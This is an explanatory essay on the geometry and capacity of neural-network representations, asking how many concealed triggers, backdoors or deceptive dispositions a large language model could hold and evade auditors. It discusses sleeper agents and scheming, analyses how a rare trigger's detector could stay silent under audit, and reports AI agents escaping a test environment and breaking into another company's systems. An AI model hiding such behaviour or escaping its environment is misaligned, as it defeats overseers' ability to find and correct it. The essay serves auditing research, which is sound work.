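# How many concealed concepts a neural network could hold, and how rare they must be to escape an audit

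## What it would mean for a model to conceal a concept

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Each layer of the network turns a piece of input into a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inner workings of such networks, have matched many recognisable concepts to patterns in these lists, such as that a passage is in French, a film review is favourable, or a statement is untrue. No one has a complete inventory of these concepts for any large model, so people who audit models for dangerous behaviour work from a partial one. The missing concepts could include important ones, such as a password that makes the model write insecure code.

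A concept is concealed if the network represents it and can act on it, but the auditor's methods fail to find it. Concealment requires no intent, and it depends on what the auditor can examine. Someone who can inspect the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine what each layer computes, may find a concept that someone who can only read the model's replies would miss.

### Features as directions

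A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for a given input. Three numbers give the coordinates of a point in ordinary space, and several thousand give a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share one running activation, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back. The stream at any depth therefore equals the encoding of the input plus everything the earlier layers have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The stream is thus a natural place to look for what the network has computed so far.

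A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Suppose a layer's activation had only three numbers, and the direction (1, 0, 0) represented "in French" while (0, 1, 0) represented "mentions a dog". A French text that briefly mentions a dog might produce the activation (1, 0.3, 0). To read a feature, one multiplies the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, and adds the products. This gives 1 for French and 0.3 for the dog.

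The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store features in this way. Early support came from networks that assign a list of numbers to each word. The difference between the lists for "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so one fixed direction leads from male to female. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak version, on which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the circle in which transformers arrange the days of the week. The weak version is much harder to refute, and most researchers who invoke the hypothesis rely on something like it.

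Whether an auditor finds a feature can also depend on how the auditor defines it. Lee and colleagues describe a small network trained on records of Othello games. When researchers used a linear probe to predict whether a square held a black or a white piece, they were right 62 to 75% of the time. When they instead predicted whether the piece was "mine" or "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. An auditor who had stopped after the first attempt might have concluded that the network did not clearly represent the board.

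### Superposition and interference

If every feature needed a direction exactly perpendicular to all the others, a layer could hold no more features than it has dimensions, and an auditor could hope to list them. Researchers had suggested for some time that networks escape this limit. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the idea its present form and demonstrated it directly. They trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were nearly always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions spread out like the corners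 of a regular pentagon.

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. It is worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input, but it causes interference. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the other pairs are 144 degrees apart, which gives overlaps (cosines) of 0.31 and −0.81. If one feature is active at strength 1 and the other four are absent, the readings are 1 for the active feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two far corners. The toy network passes its readings through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the far corners then read zero. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU makes the neighbours read zero too, but it lowers the true reading to 0.69.

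The trick fails when certain features are active at the same time. If the features at the two neighbours of a corner are active and the corner's own feature is not, the absent feature has a reading of 0.62 and the two active ones have readings of only 0.19 each. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller than in a plane, perhaps 0.05, so that one active feature adds only 0.05 to the reading of another. But many small contributions can still add up, so the number of features active at once matters a great deal.

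Rare features can share storage with few errors because they are seldom active together. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number by pointing in opposite directions. If a ReLU is applied when the features are read out, errors occur only when both are active. If each is active on one input in a thousand, independently of the other, that happens on one input in a million. Rarity also makes an auditor unlikely to come across a feature by chance, and most of the worry about concealed concepts comes from these two effects together.

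A network may not store a feature even when doing so would take little capacity. In the toy models, a feature could get its own dimension, share dimensions with other features, or not be learned at all, depending partly on its importance to the training objective. A concept that almost never comes up in training contributes little to that objective.

The best direction for reading a feature can also differ from the direction along which the network writes it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature whose directions overlap. If "cat" lies along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), a text about a happy cat gives (1.6, 0.8), and reading along the "cat" direction returns 1.6 where it should return 1. Reading along (1, −0.75) returns 1, because that direction is perpendicular to "happy". Two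 features in two dimensions can always be separated this way unless their directions lie on one line. Once features outnumber dimensions, no set of linear readings can remove all the interference.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Single neurons in these models often respond to several unrelated concepts, as they would under superposition, but this can also happen in networks with more than enough dimensions to represent each concept separately.

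### Triggers, backdoors and dispositions

"Concealed concept" can mean at least three things. A trigger is an input pattern that switches on a hidden behaviour, such as a string of characters, a date or a turn of phrase. A backdoor is the hidden behaviour together with its dependence on the trigger, planted through training or changes to the weights. A deceptive disposition is a general tendency to mislead the people overseeing the model, without a fixed trigger.

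A feature can stay inactive until someone types its trigger. There are about 95 million billion possible passwords of twelve random lower-case letters. Suppose a model reads a billion documents a day, each with a thousand places where such a password could begin, and suppose (generously) that the documents consist of random letters. The expected wait for an accidental match with one particular password is about 260 years. A feature that only recognises that password would stay inactive throughout, so the model's ordinary traffic would not reveal it. By contrast, normal use may produce a date or a common phrase every day.

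The behaviour that a trigger sets off is less isolated in the network than the trigger itself. A model that can write insecure code on command probably has features for insecure code that are also active when it reviews someone else's bugs. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites work by Lasnier and colleagues, who studied backdoors that switch a model's output language and found that the components the trigger activates overlap substantially with those that encode the output language in normal use. If backdoors generally work this way, the network may have learned nothing new except how to recognise the trigger. An auditor could then find the feature for the behaviour and label it correctly without learning that a trigger activates it.

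A disposition to mislead overseers when that is advantageous, and behave well otherwise, requires more computation, because the network has to work out, over a wide range of inputs, whether the present situation is an occasion to mislead. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) treats the ability to arrive at scheming as a strategy, and to carry it out in at least some settings, as a prerequisite for any harm from a scheming model. *Scheming AIs* (2023) treats this extra reasoning as a real disadvantage, and gives the example of a 1,000-layer network that must use at least ten steps for it before starting on the task at hand. It also notes that a model with some form of memory might not have to repeat this reasoning on every pass. A disposition that shapes decisions is therefore likely to be active far more often than a password nobody uses, though the argument does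 not show that it is always active.

If a feature is active often, an ordinary sample of inputs will contain cases of it, but an auditor may still not recognise them. A feature active on nearly every input could be especially hard to recognise, because there are few inputs without it to compare against. Anthropic, which built the deliberately backdoored "sleeper agent" models, has suggested that it may be very hard for a deceiving model not to "think" about deception, which would leave traces in its activations. Its researchers call it an open question whether this holds for deception that nobody planted.

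The boundary between backdoor and disposition is blurry. *Conditional misalignment* describes models that misbehave only in certain contexts because of accidents in their training data. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) compares a deceptively aligned model, one that cooperates in training only for strategic reasons, to a backdoored one, because both behave well except on inputs that are rare in training. An attacker can pick a trigger at random, but the occasion for unplanted deception has to arise from the training data and the design of the network. That may narrow an auditor's search a little, since the auditor can at least look for features of the input that would indicate the model was no longer in training.

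### What an auditor has to work with

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can send prompts and read replies, but a backdoor shows up only if a prompt happens to contain its trigger. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that such methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. Deception poses a separate problem. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that a model's replies may look harmless when the reasoning behind them is not.

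An auditor with access to activations can watch features as the model runs, but a trigger's feature stays inactive until the trigger appears. The weights must contain whatever recognises the trigger even when it is inactive, so an auditor who can read them could conceivably search for it without having the trigger. Training data may contain the examples that taught the behaviour. An auditor with a clean copy, meaning the same model from before the suspected tampering, can compare the two directly. An earlier saved version of the model will do if someone added a backdoor late, but there may be no clean version if a disposition formed gradually during the original training.

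These arrangements are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but papers define "grey-box" differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes word probabilities and some activation patterns in grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to a deployed system's logs and prompts without any of the model's internals. It is safer to state what the auditor can access than to rely on the label.

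Real investigators often have little access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe one case in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The only outside investigators were three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. But in Goyal and colleagues' own experiments on detecting lies by four language models, the crucial gain came from access to a single hidden layer, the one nearest the output. Further access sometimes failed to help with kinds of lie absent from the detector's training.

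Researchers often read activations with linear probes or sparse autoencoders. A linear probe uses one direction to predict one property, which researchers must name in advance. The simplest method, which Anthropic used on its sleeper agents, averages the activations for texts that have the property, subtracts the average for texts that lack it, and scores new texts along the resulting direction. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to name properties in advance. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions that it learns from a sample. Researchers then try to label the entries. If a concept never occurs in the sample, the autoencoder has no examples from which to learn it.

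Researchers commonly score detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how rare positive cases are. A detector that flags every triggered prompt and 1% of the others has an AUROC of at least 0.99. But if one prompt in a million carries the trigger, that detector will raise about ten thousand false alarms for each triggered prompt it catches.

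### Four questions, and several meanings of "capacity"

Asking how many concealed concepts a model could hold runs together four questions that have very different answers:

1. How many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a layer? This is pure geometry, and depends on the number of dimensions and the overlap one tolerates.
2. How many of them could a network use, when several features are active at once and each must stay readable through the interference of the rest?
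3. How many does training fill?
4. How many of the filled ones would an auditor miss, given a certain kind of access and a certain number of samples?

A layer with room for an astronomical number of concepts might conceal none of them from auditors. It might also conceal just one, and that one could be a serious problem.

The word "capacity" makes these questions easy to confuse. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that are called capacity or come up in discussions of it. Even the pentagon has several. Its five features in two dimensions give a ratio of 2.5 features per dimension, while a different measure, also called feature capacity, assigns each feature two-fifths of a dimension. The total under that measure is 2, and it can never exceed the number of dimensions, however many features there are. Other definitions count the distinct messages a layer can carry at a given numerical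 precision, or the functions a network of a given size can compute. Two papers may therefore report very different capacities for the same layer without contradicting each other.

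## How many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a layer of 8,192 numbers

Meta's Llama 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 72B, two large models whose weights anyone can download, both have a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide. This section uses that width, written d, throughout. At most 8,192 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit rises very steeply with the amount of overlap allowed.

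From here on, "overlap" means the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between two directions. An overlap of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, and an overlap of 0.05 to about 87 degrees.

### Why two random directions are nearly perpendicular

We can pick a random direction by drawing 8,192 independent numbers from a standard bell curve and dividing each by the length of the vector they form. To find the cosine between this direction and a fixed one, we can choose the axes so that the fixed direction is the first axis. The cosine is then the first number drawn divided by the length. The first number is typically about 1 in size, and the length is about √8,192, or 90.5, because it is the square root of a sum of 8,192 squares that average 1 each. In a layer of d numbers, the cosine is therefore typically about 1/√d in size, which is 0.011 here, and the angle is about 89.4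 degrees.

The argument works because the length hardly varies from one draw to the next. Its standard deviation is about 0.7, less than 1% of the average length of 90.5. This is an example of concentration of measure: a quantity that depends only a little on each of many independent random numbers almost always lands close to its average. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) gives a geometric version. Whichever direction is chosen as the north pole of a ball of radius 1, a slab around the equator must be almost 2 wide to contain 99% of the ball in two dimensions, but only 0.057 wide in 8,192 dimensions.

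In ordinary three-dimensional space, two random directions overlap by more than 0.1 nine times out of ten. In d dimensions, the chance that they overlap by more than ε satisfies a standard bound:

P(|cos| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−dε²/2)

Here exp(x) means e to the power x. For d = 8,192 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about −41, and the chance is at most about 3 in a billion billion.

### Counting by random draws

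A set of N random directions forms fewer than N²/2 pairs, and each pair has a chance of at most 2·exp(−dε²/2) of overlapping by more than ε. The chance that at least one pair does so is at most the sum of these chances, which is less than N²·exp(−dε²/2). When N is exp(dε²/4), this bound equals 1, so there is some chance that no pair overlaps by more than ε. The space therefore has room for at least exp(dε²/4) directions with no overlap above ε.

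With a permitted overlap of ε = 0.1, random selection gives about 800 million directions, and at ε = 0.2 it gives about 4 × 10³⁵. At ε = 0.05 it gives only about 170, far fewer than the 8,192 axes, which have no overlap at all. Random selection gives more than 8,192 directions once ε exceeds about 0.066.

For a fixed permitted overlap ε, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the width d. That may mean very little for a particular layer, because the exponent is proportional to dε², which can be small. The smallest GPT-2 model has a width of 768, for which the same argument gives only about 7 directions at an overlap of 0.1. Reaching 800 million would require an overlap of 0.33. Halving the permitted overlap reduces the count as much as cutting the width to a quarter. At an overlap of 0.1, every 277 extra dimensions double the count.

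Drawing all the directions at once is also wasteful, because a single pair that overlaps by more than ε disqualifies the whole set. If we instead draw them one at a time and discard any that overlaps an earlier one by more than ε, each direction we keep rules out at most a fraction 2·exp(−dε²/2) of all possible directions. We can therefore keep adding directions until we have at least ½·exp(dε²/2), roughly the square of the earlier count.

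| Largest overlap allowed (ε) | dε² | Minimum count, all drawn at once | Minimum count, discarding bad draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20.5 | 170 | 14,000 |
| 0.1 | 81.9 | 8 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.2 | 327.7 | 4 × 10³⁵ | 7 × 10⁷⁰ |

The usual reference for the exponential count is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, which Shi and colleagues also cite. Under the lemma, any N points, in a space of any number of dimensions, can be mapped linearly into a space of (ln N)/ε² dimensions, up to a constant factor, without changing any distance between them by more than a fraction ε. N perpendicular arrows of length 1 that start at the same point need N dimensions. Applying the map to their tips and starting point barely changes their lengths or the distances between their tips, so the angles between the arrows stay close to 90 degrees.

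The lemma gives the width needed to fit N directions with no overlap above ε. With the constant from the pair count above, that width is 4·(ln N)/ε². Ten trillion directions with no overlap above 0.1 would need about 12,000 dimensions by this formula, though a more efficient arrangement could fit them in fewer.

### The most that any arrangement could hold

All of these counts are minimums. The Welch bound, from 1974, limits what any arrangement can achieve. Take N directions, with N larger than d, and make a square table of the cosines between every two of them, including each direction with itself. The diagonal consists of N ones, so the table's eigenvalues add up to N. At most d of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in d dimensions. The sum of the squares of all the entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when d eigenvalues share the total equally.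 It is therefore at least N²/d. Taking away the N ones on the diagonal and dividing by the N(N − 1) other entries gives

average squared overlap ≥ (N − d) / (d(N − 1))

The largest overlap must be at least the square root of this. When N is much larger than d, the right-hand side is close to 1/d, so some pair must overlap by at least about 0.011. Random directions have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/d, so random placement already nearly minimizes the average. A careful arrangement can only make the overlaps more even.

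The Welch bound is strict when the overlap limit is below 1/√d. In 8,192 dimensions, at most about 10,300 directions fit with no overlap above 0.005, and at most about 45,000 with none above 0.01. Far more fit when the limit is just above 1/√d. Bandeira and colleagues describe structured sets of m² + m vectors, each a list of m complex numbers, whose overlaps never exceed 1/√m. A complex number is a pair of ordinary numbers, so with m = 4,096 such a set provides nearly 17 million directions in 8,192 ordinary dimensions, with no overlap above 0.016. If we drew the same number of directions at random, the largest overlap would be about 0.087. The figure of 170 at an overlap of 0.05 therefore reflects a weakness of the random argument and is a poor guide to how many directions the space can hold.

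*A remark on covering* (Temlyakov, 2013) quotes a more general upper bound for larger overlaps, exp(C·dε²·ln(2/ε)), where C is a constant. Without a value for C we can't turn this into a number for our layer, but it does show that no arrangement can improve on the dependence on dε² by more than a logarithmic factor in the exponent. Even that factor can change the count a great deal. At ε = 0.1 the logarithm is about 3, and tripling the exponent in the simple random count would raise it from 8 × 10⁸ to about 5 × 10²⁶. We can therefore estimate the overlap required for a given number of directions much more precisely than the number that fits at a given overlap.

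### Ten trillion directions

The training text of a large model contains roughly ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so ten trillion is a generous guess at how many concepts a model could have learned. If we place ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions, each one overlaps its closest neighbour by about 0.083 on average. With only 100,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the average is about 0.16. The wider layer therefore holds a hundred million times as many directions with about half the overlap.

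These figures describe a typical direction, whose largest overlap with any other is approximately √(2·ln N/d). The largest overlap over all pairs is √2 times as much, approximately √(4·ln N/d), because ten trillion directions form about 5 × 10²⁵ pairs, while each direction belongs to only about ten trillion of them. The worst pair overlaps by about 0.12 among the ten trillion directions, and by about 0.23 among the 100,000 in the narrower layer.

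The typical figure describes how cleanly an ordinary feature could be stored, but a guarantee that covers every feature has to use the worst pair. Discarding bad draws lowers the worst-pair figure to about 0.086, close to the figure for a typical direction before any discarding. Random placement is close to optimal for very large sets in the sense that a better arrangement can remove the unlucky pairs, but the known ceiling leaves limited room for improvement beyond that.

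An overlap of 0.083 is probably harmless between two features, though the interference still adds up when many are active at once.

### Overlaps in real language models

A trained network's directions need not be random. The easiest place to check is the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the model's vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by comparing the final activation with that token's row. With more than fifty thousand tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, the rows can't all be perpendicular to each other.

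*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) measured these overlaps in four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/width, as the geometry predicts. This is weak evidence about how the rows are arranged, because random rows and the best possible rows have nearly the same average. Tokens are also a convenient stand-in for concepts, and the concepts in a model's middle layers might be arranged differently.

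The same researchers trained small toy networks in which they could see every feature's direction. The most common features had longer vectors, and their average squared overlaps were close to the Welch minimum. These vectors were also closer than random ones to an equal-angle arrangement, in which all pairs overlap by the same amount. Such an arrangement can have at most d(d + 1)/2 members in d real-valued dimensions, which is about 34 million for 8,192. Rarer features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps. If large models behave the same way, a rare concept's direction will tend to overlap with others more than the averages suggest, and counts that treat all directions alike will overstate how easily it fits.

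### A detector that stays silent

To remain hidden, a trigger's feature must also stay inactive on ordinary inputs. The same geometry bounds how often it would become active by accident. Suppose a detector has its own direction and fires when the cosine between that direction and an input's activation is above a threshold θ.

If the detector's direction is random, the chance that it fires on any given activation is at most exp(−dθ²/2). The earlier bound had an extra factor of 2 because it counted negative cosines as well as positive ones. With d = 8,192 and θ = 0.1, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the chance that the detector fires even once over a trillion tokens is less than two in a million. The threshold θ matters as much here as the permitted overlap did before. At θ = 0.05, the bound rises to about 1 in 28,000, which allows tens of millions of accidental firings over the same trillion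 tokens.

The bound holds for any distribution of activations, as long as the detector's direction is chosen at random and independently of the activations, because the probability is over the choice of direction. Researchers have proved similar bounds for deliberately edited language models.

But a detector that has nothing to do with the model's activations would not respond to the trigger either. To be useful, it has to line up with the activation that the trigger produces, which comes from the same layers that process everything else. If those layers only produce activations within a small part of the space, the trigger's activation will lie there too. The part of the detector's direction that responds to it must also lie there, so the d in the bound should be the dimension of that smaller part.

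Suppose the activations vary in only 200 dimensions, and the detector's direction is random within them. At θ = 0.1, the bound on the chance of firing becomes exp(−1), or 37%. The actual chance would be about 8%, so an auditor would see the detector fire on about one token in thirteen. The bound returns to its earlier value of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ only when the threshold rises to 0.64, which requires the trigger to produce an activation pointing largely along the detector's direction. The simple random argument for packing also weakens, and now guarantees fewer than two directions at an overlap of 0.1.

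### How many dimensions do activations really use?

The usual measure is the participation ratio. It is calculated from the variances of the activations along the perpendicular directions in which they vary independently. The ratio is the square of the sum of these variances, divided by the sum of their squares. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes it as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum. It equals the layer's full width if the activations vary equally in all directions, and 1 if they vary only along a single line.

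The participation ratio is also close to the quantity needed for the detector argument. For two unrelated activations, each with the overall average subtracted, the average squared dot product is the sum of the squared variances, and the product of their average squared lengths is the square of the summed variances. The typical cosine between them is therefore about 1 divided by the square root of the participation ratio. For random directions it was 1/√d, so the participation ratio replaces d when a detector points along an activation the model produces.

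In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) measured participation ratios in the residual streams of eighteen models after removing the few directions most closely tied to next-token prediction. The large remainder had a participation ratio of 36.0 in Llama 70B and 42.5 in Qwen 72B, both with a width of 8,192. Wider models did not have higher values.

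With a participation ratio of 36, the cosine between two unrelated activations typically has a magnitude of about 0.17. If the cosines follow a bell curve, a detector pointing along one activation, with a threshold of 0.1, would fire on roughly a quarter of the others. By this measure, the assumption of 200 dimensions was too high.

The measurements used structured sets of prompts, which is one reason to hesitate before replacing 8,192 with 36. Similar prompts leave much of what a model can represent unused, and a participation ratio cannot exceed the number of prompts minus one. Broader text might well give higher values. Guda used three prompt sets of different diversity, and the most varied did not give a clearly higher figure for the remainder, but these sets are still far from a representative sample of everything a model reads.

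The other directions can also hold much of the variance even when the participation ratio is low. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and each of the other 8,191 has a variance of 0.01. The participation ratio is only 3.3, yet the other directions together hold 45% of the variance. Guda's experiments suggest that models use the low-variance part of the residual stream, because interfering with it disrupted the text they generated. A detector that responded mainly to low-variance directions could be much quieter than the participation ratio implies.

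The intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of coordinates needed to move around locally among them, is also small, but it doesn't limit how many perpendicular directions they can span. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates it in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048, where it peaked at about 19 to 22, or 1 to 3% of the width. A long wire bent through a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but it can still extend along all three of the room's dimensions. Similarly, activations with an intrinsic dimension of 20 could extend along hundreds or thousands of perpendicular directions, so substituting 20 for d in the detector bound would be a mistake. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) notes more generally that intrinsic dimension, covariance rank and effective rank measure different properties and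 need not agree.

None of these studies measured what matters most for a concealed trigger, which is how much of the activation it produces lies in directions that ordinary text hardly uses. If a large share does, a detector for the trigger could respond to ordinary text almost as little as the calculation for 8,192 dimensions predicts. If the share is small, ordinary text will probably set the detector off fairly often, although an auditor who doesn't know the detector's direction would still have to find it in the data.

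## How many stored concepts a model can read and use

A concealed trigger can change what a model writes only if later layers read the trigger's feature while other features are active and combine it with whatever else the behaviour depends on. The weights must also have room to specify all of this. These requirements limit the number of usable concepts to far fewer than the astronomical number of possible directions, and the limit depends mainly on how many parameters the model has.

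### Reading a feature while others are active

Garg and colleagues separate two ideas that researchers had often treated as equivalent. Linear representation means that an activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Linear accessibility means that a fixed reading direction for each feature recovers its value to within a tolerance ε. They asked how many dimensions d a layer needs to meet both conditions for m features if at most k are active at once. The values can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and every reading must be off by less than ε for every combination of k features, even combinations that no text would produce.

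If any method of reading the features is allowed, about k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough for m features with k active at once, up to a constant factor. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others developed around 2006. The features' directions can be random. To decode an activation, one finds the list of feature values that would produce it and whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Under the theorem's conditions, that list is exactly right. For a billion features, k·ln(m/k) is about 355 with 20 active and about 4,500 with 300 active, so a layer with 8,192 dimensions has ample room for 20 and possibly enough for 300, depending on the constant.

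A neuron can't carry out this search, because it only computes one weighted sum and applies a simple function such as a ReLU. Compressed sensing is therefore a better guide to what an auditor who already knew the directions could recover than to what the next layer could use.

For linear readings, the cost rises from roughly k to roughly k². Suppose that no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, and that we read each feature along its own direction. Each active feature then adds at most ε/k to the reading of another, and k of them add at most ε. We already have a formula for the width at which m random directions stay below a given overlap, namely 4·(ln m)/overlap². Putting in ε/k gives

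d = 4k²·(ln m)/ε²

For any fixed k, the number of readable features still grows exponentially with the width, but the proof requires (4/ε²)·k²·ln m dimensions, which grows with the square of k. If a feature is either present (1) or absent (0), a tolerance ε of ½ is enough to tell which, and the factor 4/ε² is then 16. For a billion features with 20 active, the proof therefore requires about 133,000 dimensions. With five active, it requires about 8,300, slightly more than the 8,192 in our layer. Discarding bad draws, as we did when packing directions, raises the guarantee for our layer to six active features.

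No arrangement of directions can do much better, because Garg and colleagues prove that linear reading requires a width d on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k). The proof starts from an m-by-m table whose entry in row i and column j is the reading of feature i when only feature j is active, at strength 1. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the table's rank can't exceed d, because every reading passes through the same d numbers. Noga Alon showed in 2003 that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features must contain a pair in which one feature changes the reading of the other by more than ε/k.

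Suppose each feature is a dot in a graph, and two dots are connected if their features interfere by more than ε/k. Every large group of dots contains a connection, so by a theorem of Pál Turán, the graph has a minimum number of connections. That minimum is high enough that some feature is connected to at least 2k others. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction. If k of these are active and no other features are, their errors add up to more than ε.

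This argument has to do more than show that some directions must crowd together, because crowded directions need not interfere. For example, we can start with well-spread directions that leave two dimensions unused. We then add a component of length 3 along one spare dimension to every writing direction, and a component of length 3 along the other to every reading direction. The writing directions of any two features now have a cosine of about 0.9, and the writing and reading directions of the same feature have a cosine of only 0.1, but the readings do not change. An auditor who compared only the writing directions might take all these features for variants of one concept. The effect depends on long vectors. Garg and colleagues show that if all the vectors have a length close to 1, a feature's reading and writing directions must nearly coincide.

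With 300 features active out of a billion, k²·ln m is about 1.9 million, so a layer of 8,192 dimensions is far too narrow for the guarantee from random directions. The formula for the minimum width gives about 237,000 times an unknown constant, which would have to be below about 1/29 for 8,192 dimensions to be enough. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each reading doesn't change how the requirement grows, because if a neuron becomes active exactly when a feature is present, its weighted sum must already separate the feature's presence from its absence.

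### Reading in the average case

Ordinary text is not chosen to activate the worst possible combination of features. If the directions are random, other features are as likely to lower a reading as to raise it, so their effects partly cancel. Each changes the reading by about 1/√d, and k of them together change it by about √(k/d). *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) derives this relation for memories that store symbols as random vectors and add them together. The theory closely matched simulations of several such designs. Memory with vectors trained by gradient descent did no better than memory with random ones.

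In the table, we apply the relation to our layer, assuming that every active feature has strength 1 and that interference follows a bell curve. We count a feature as present if its reading is above ½.

| Features active at once | Typical interference | Chance that an absent feature reads as present | Expected false readings among a billion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ | practically none |
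| 50 | 0.08 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 |
| 300 | 0.19 | 0.0045 | 4.5 million |

On average, the layer could handle about 50 active features, roughly ten times as many as the worst-case proof guarantees. With 300, the readings are far too unreliable to give a complete list of the active features, and changing the threshold wouldn't fix that. Frady and colleagues put the capacity of their memories at slightly more than half a bit per neuron for large sets of symbols, or somewhat over 4,100 bits for 8,192 neurons, but specifying which 300 of a billion features are active takes about 6,900 bits.

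These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the directions make full use of 8,192 dimensions. If activations mostly vary in far fewer dimensions, as Guda's measurements suggest, interference will be greater.

A model could detect a single concealed trigger more reliably than the table implies. With 300 other features active, a trigger's feature at strength 1 and a threshold of ½ would give a false alarm on about one token in 220, which is too often to stay concealed. If the trigger instead produced a signal of strength 3 and the threshold were 1.5, noise would set it off only about twice in a million billion tokens. An ordinary feature of that strength would disturb many other readings whenever it was active, but a trigger's feature is almost never active, so it would rarely disturb them. Interference therefore only weakly limits how many inactive triggers a layer could hold. Ordinary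 training may not produce signals this strong, however. In the toy networks that Liu, Liu and Gore studied, rare features had shorter vectors than common ones.

An auditor's linear probe may also understate what a network can read, so a mediocre probe score is weak evidence that a model lacks a feature. Shi and colleagues return to two features that share one number by pointing in opposite directions. The best linear prediction explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare they are, but a ReLU explains 99.9% if each is active on one input in a thousand.

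### Computing with shared neurons

Garg and colleagues point out that if the next layer has n neurons, it makes only n linear readings. It can't give each of a billion readable features its own neuron. For the model to act on more features than it has neurons, the features must share neurons for computation as well as storage.

Recognising a trigger is a computation of this kind, because a trigger is usually a combination. A twelve-letter password, for example, requires particular letters in particular places. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied the simplest combinations, in which each new feature is the AND of two existing ones and is active only when both are. They considered a network design with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, which must be able to compute any chosen list of such features through changes to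 its parameters alone. They proved that the list can contain at most on the order of n²/log n features.

The proof works by counting tasks. Given m pairs of existing features, there are m! ways to assign their ANDs to outputs, and each assignment is a separate task. The network needs a different parameter setting for each task, because if two tasks shared a setting, it would do the same thing for both and get at least one wrong. Distinguishing m! settings takes log₂(m!) bits, which is roughly m·log₂ m. A network with a fixed number of layers, each connecting n neurons to n neurons, has on the order of n² parameters. If each parameter carries a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least on the order of m·log m.

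The argument also covers networks that only rearrange features. It still holds if a network is permanently wrong on a fixed share, below half, of a suitable set of test inputs. Adler and Shavit count only tasks that differ on so many of these inputs that the errors can't make one task look like another, and enough such tasks remain.

By this count, a single matrix connecting 8,192 neurons to 8,192 others, with 4 bits in each of its 67 million parameters, can compute at most about 12 million ANDs. The same width has room for at least 3 × 10¹⁷ directions with overlaps no greater than 0.1. In general, storing m features takes a width on the order of log m, while computing them takes an exponentially larger width, on the order of √(m·log m).

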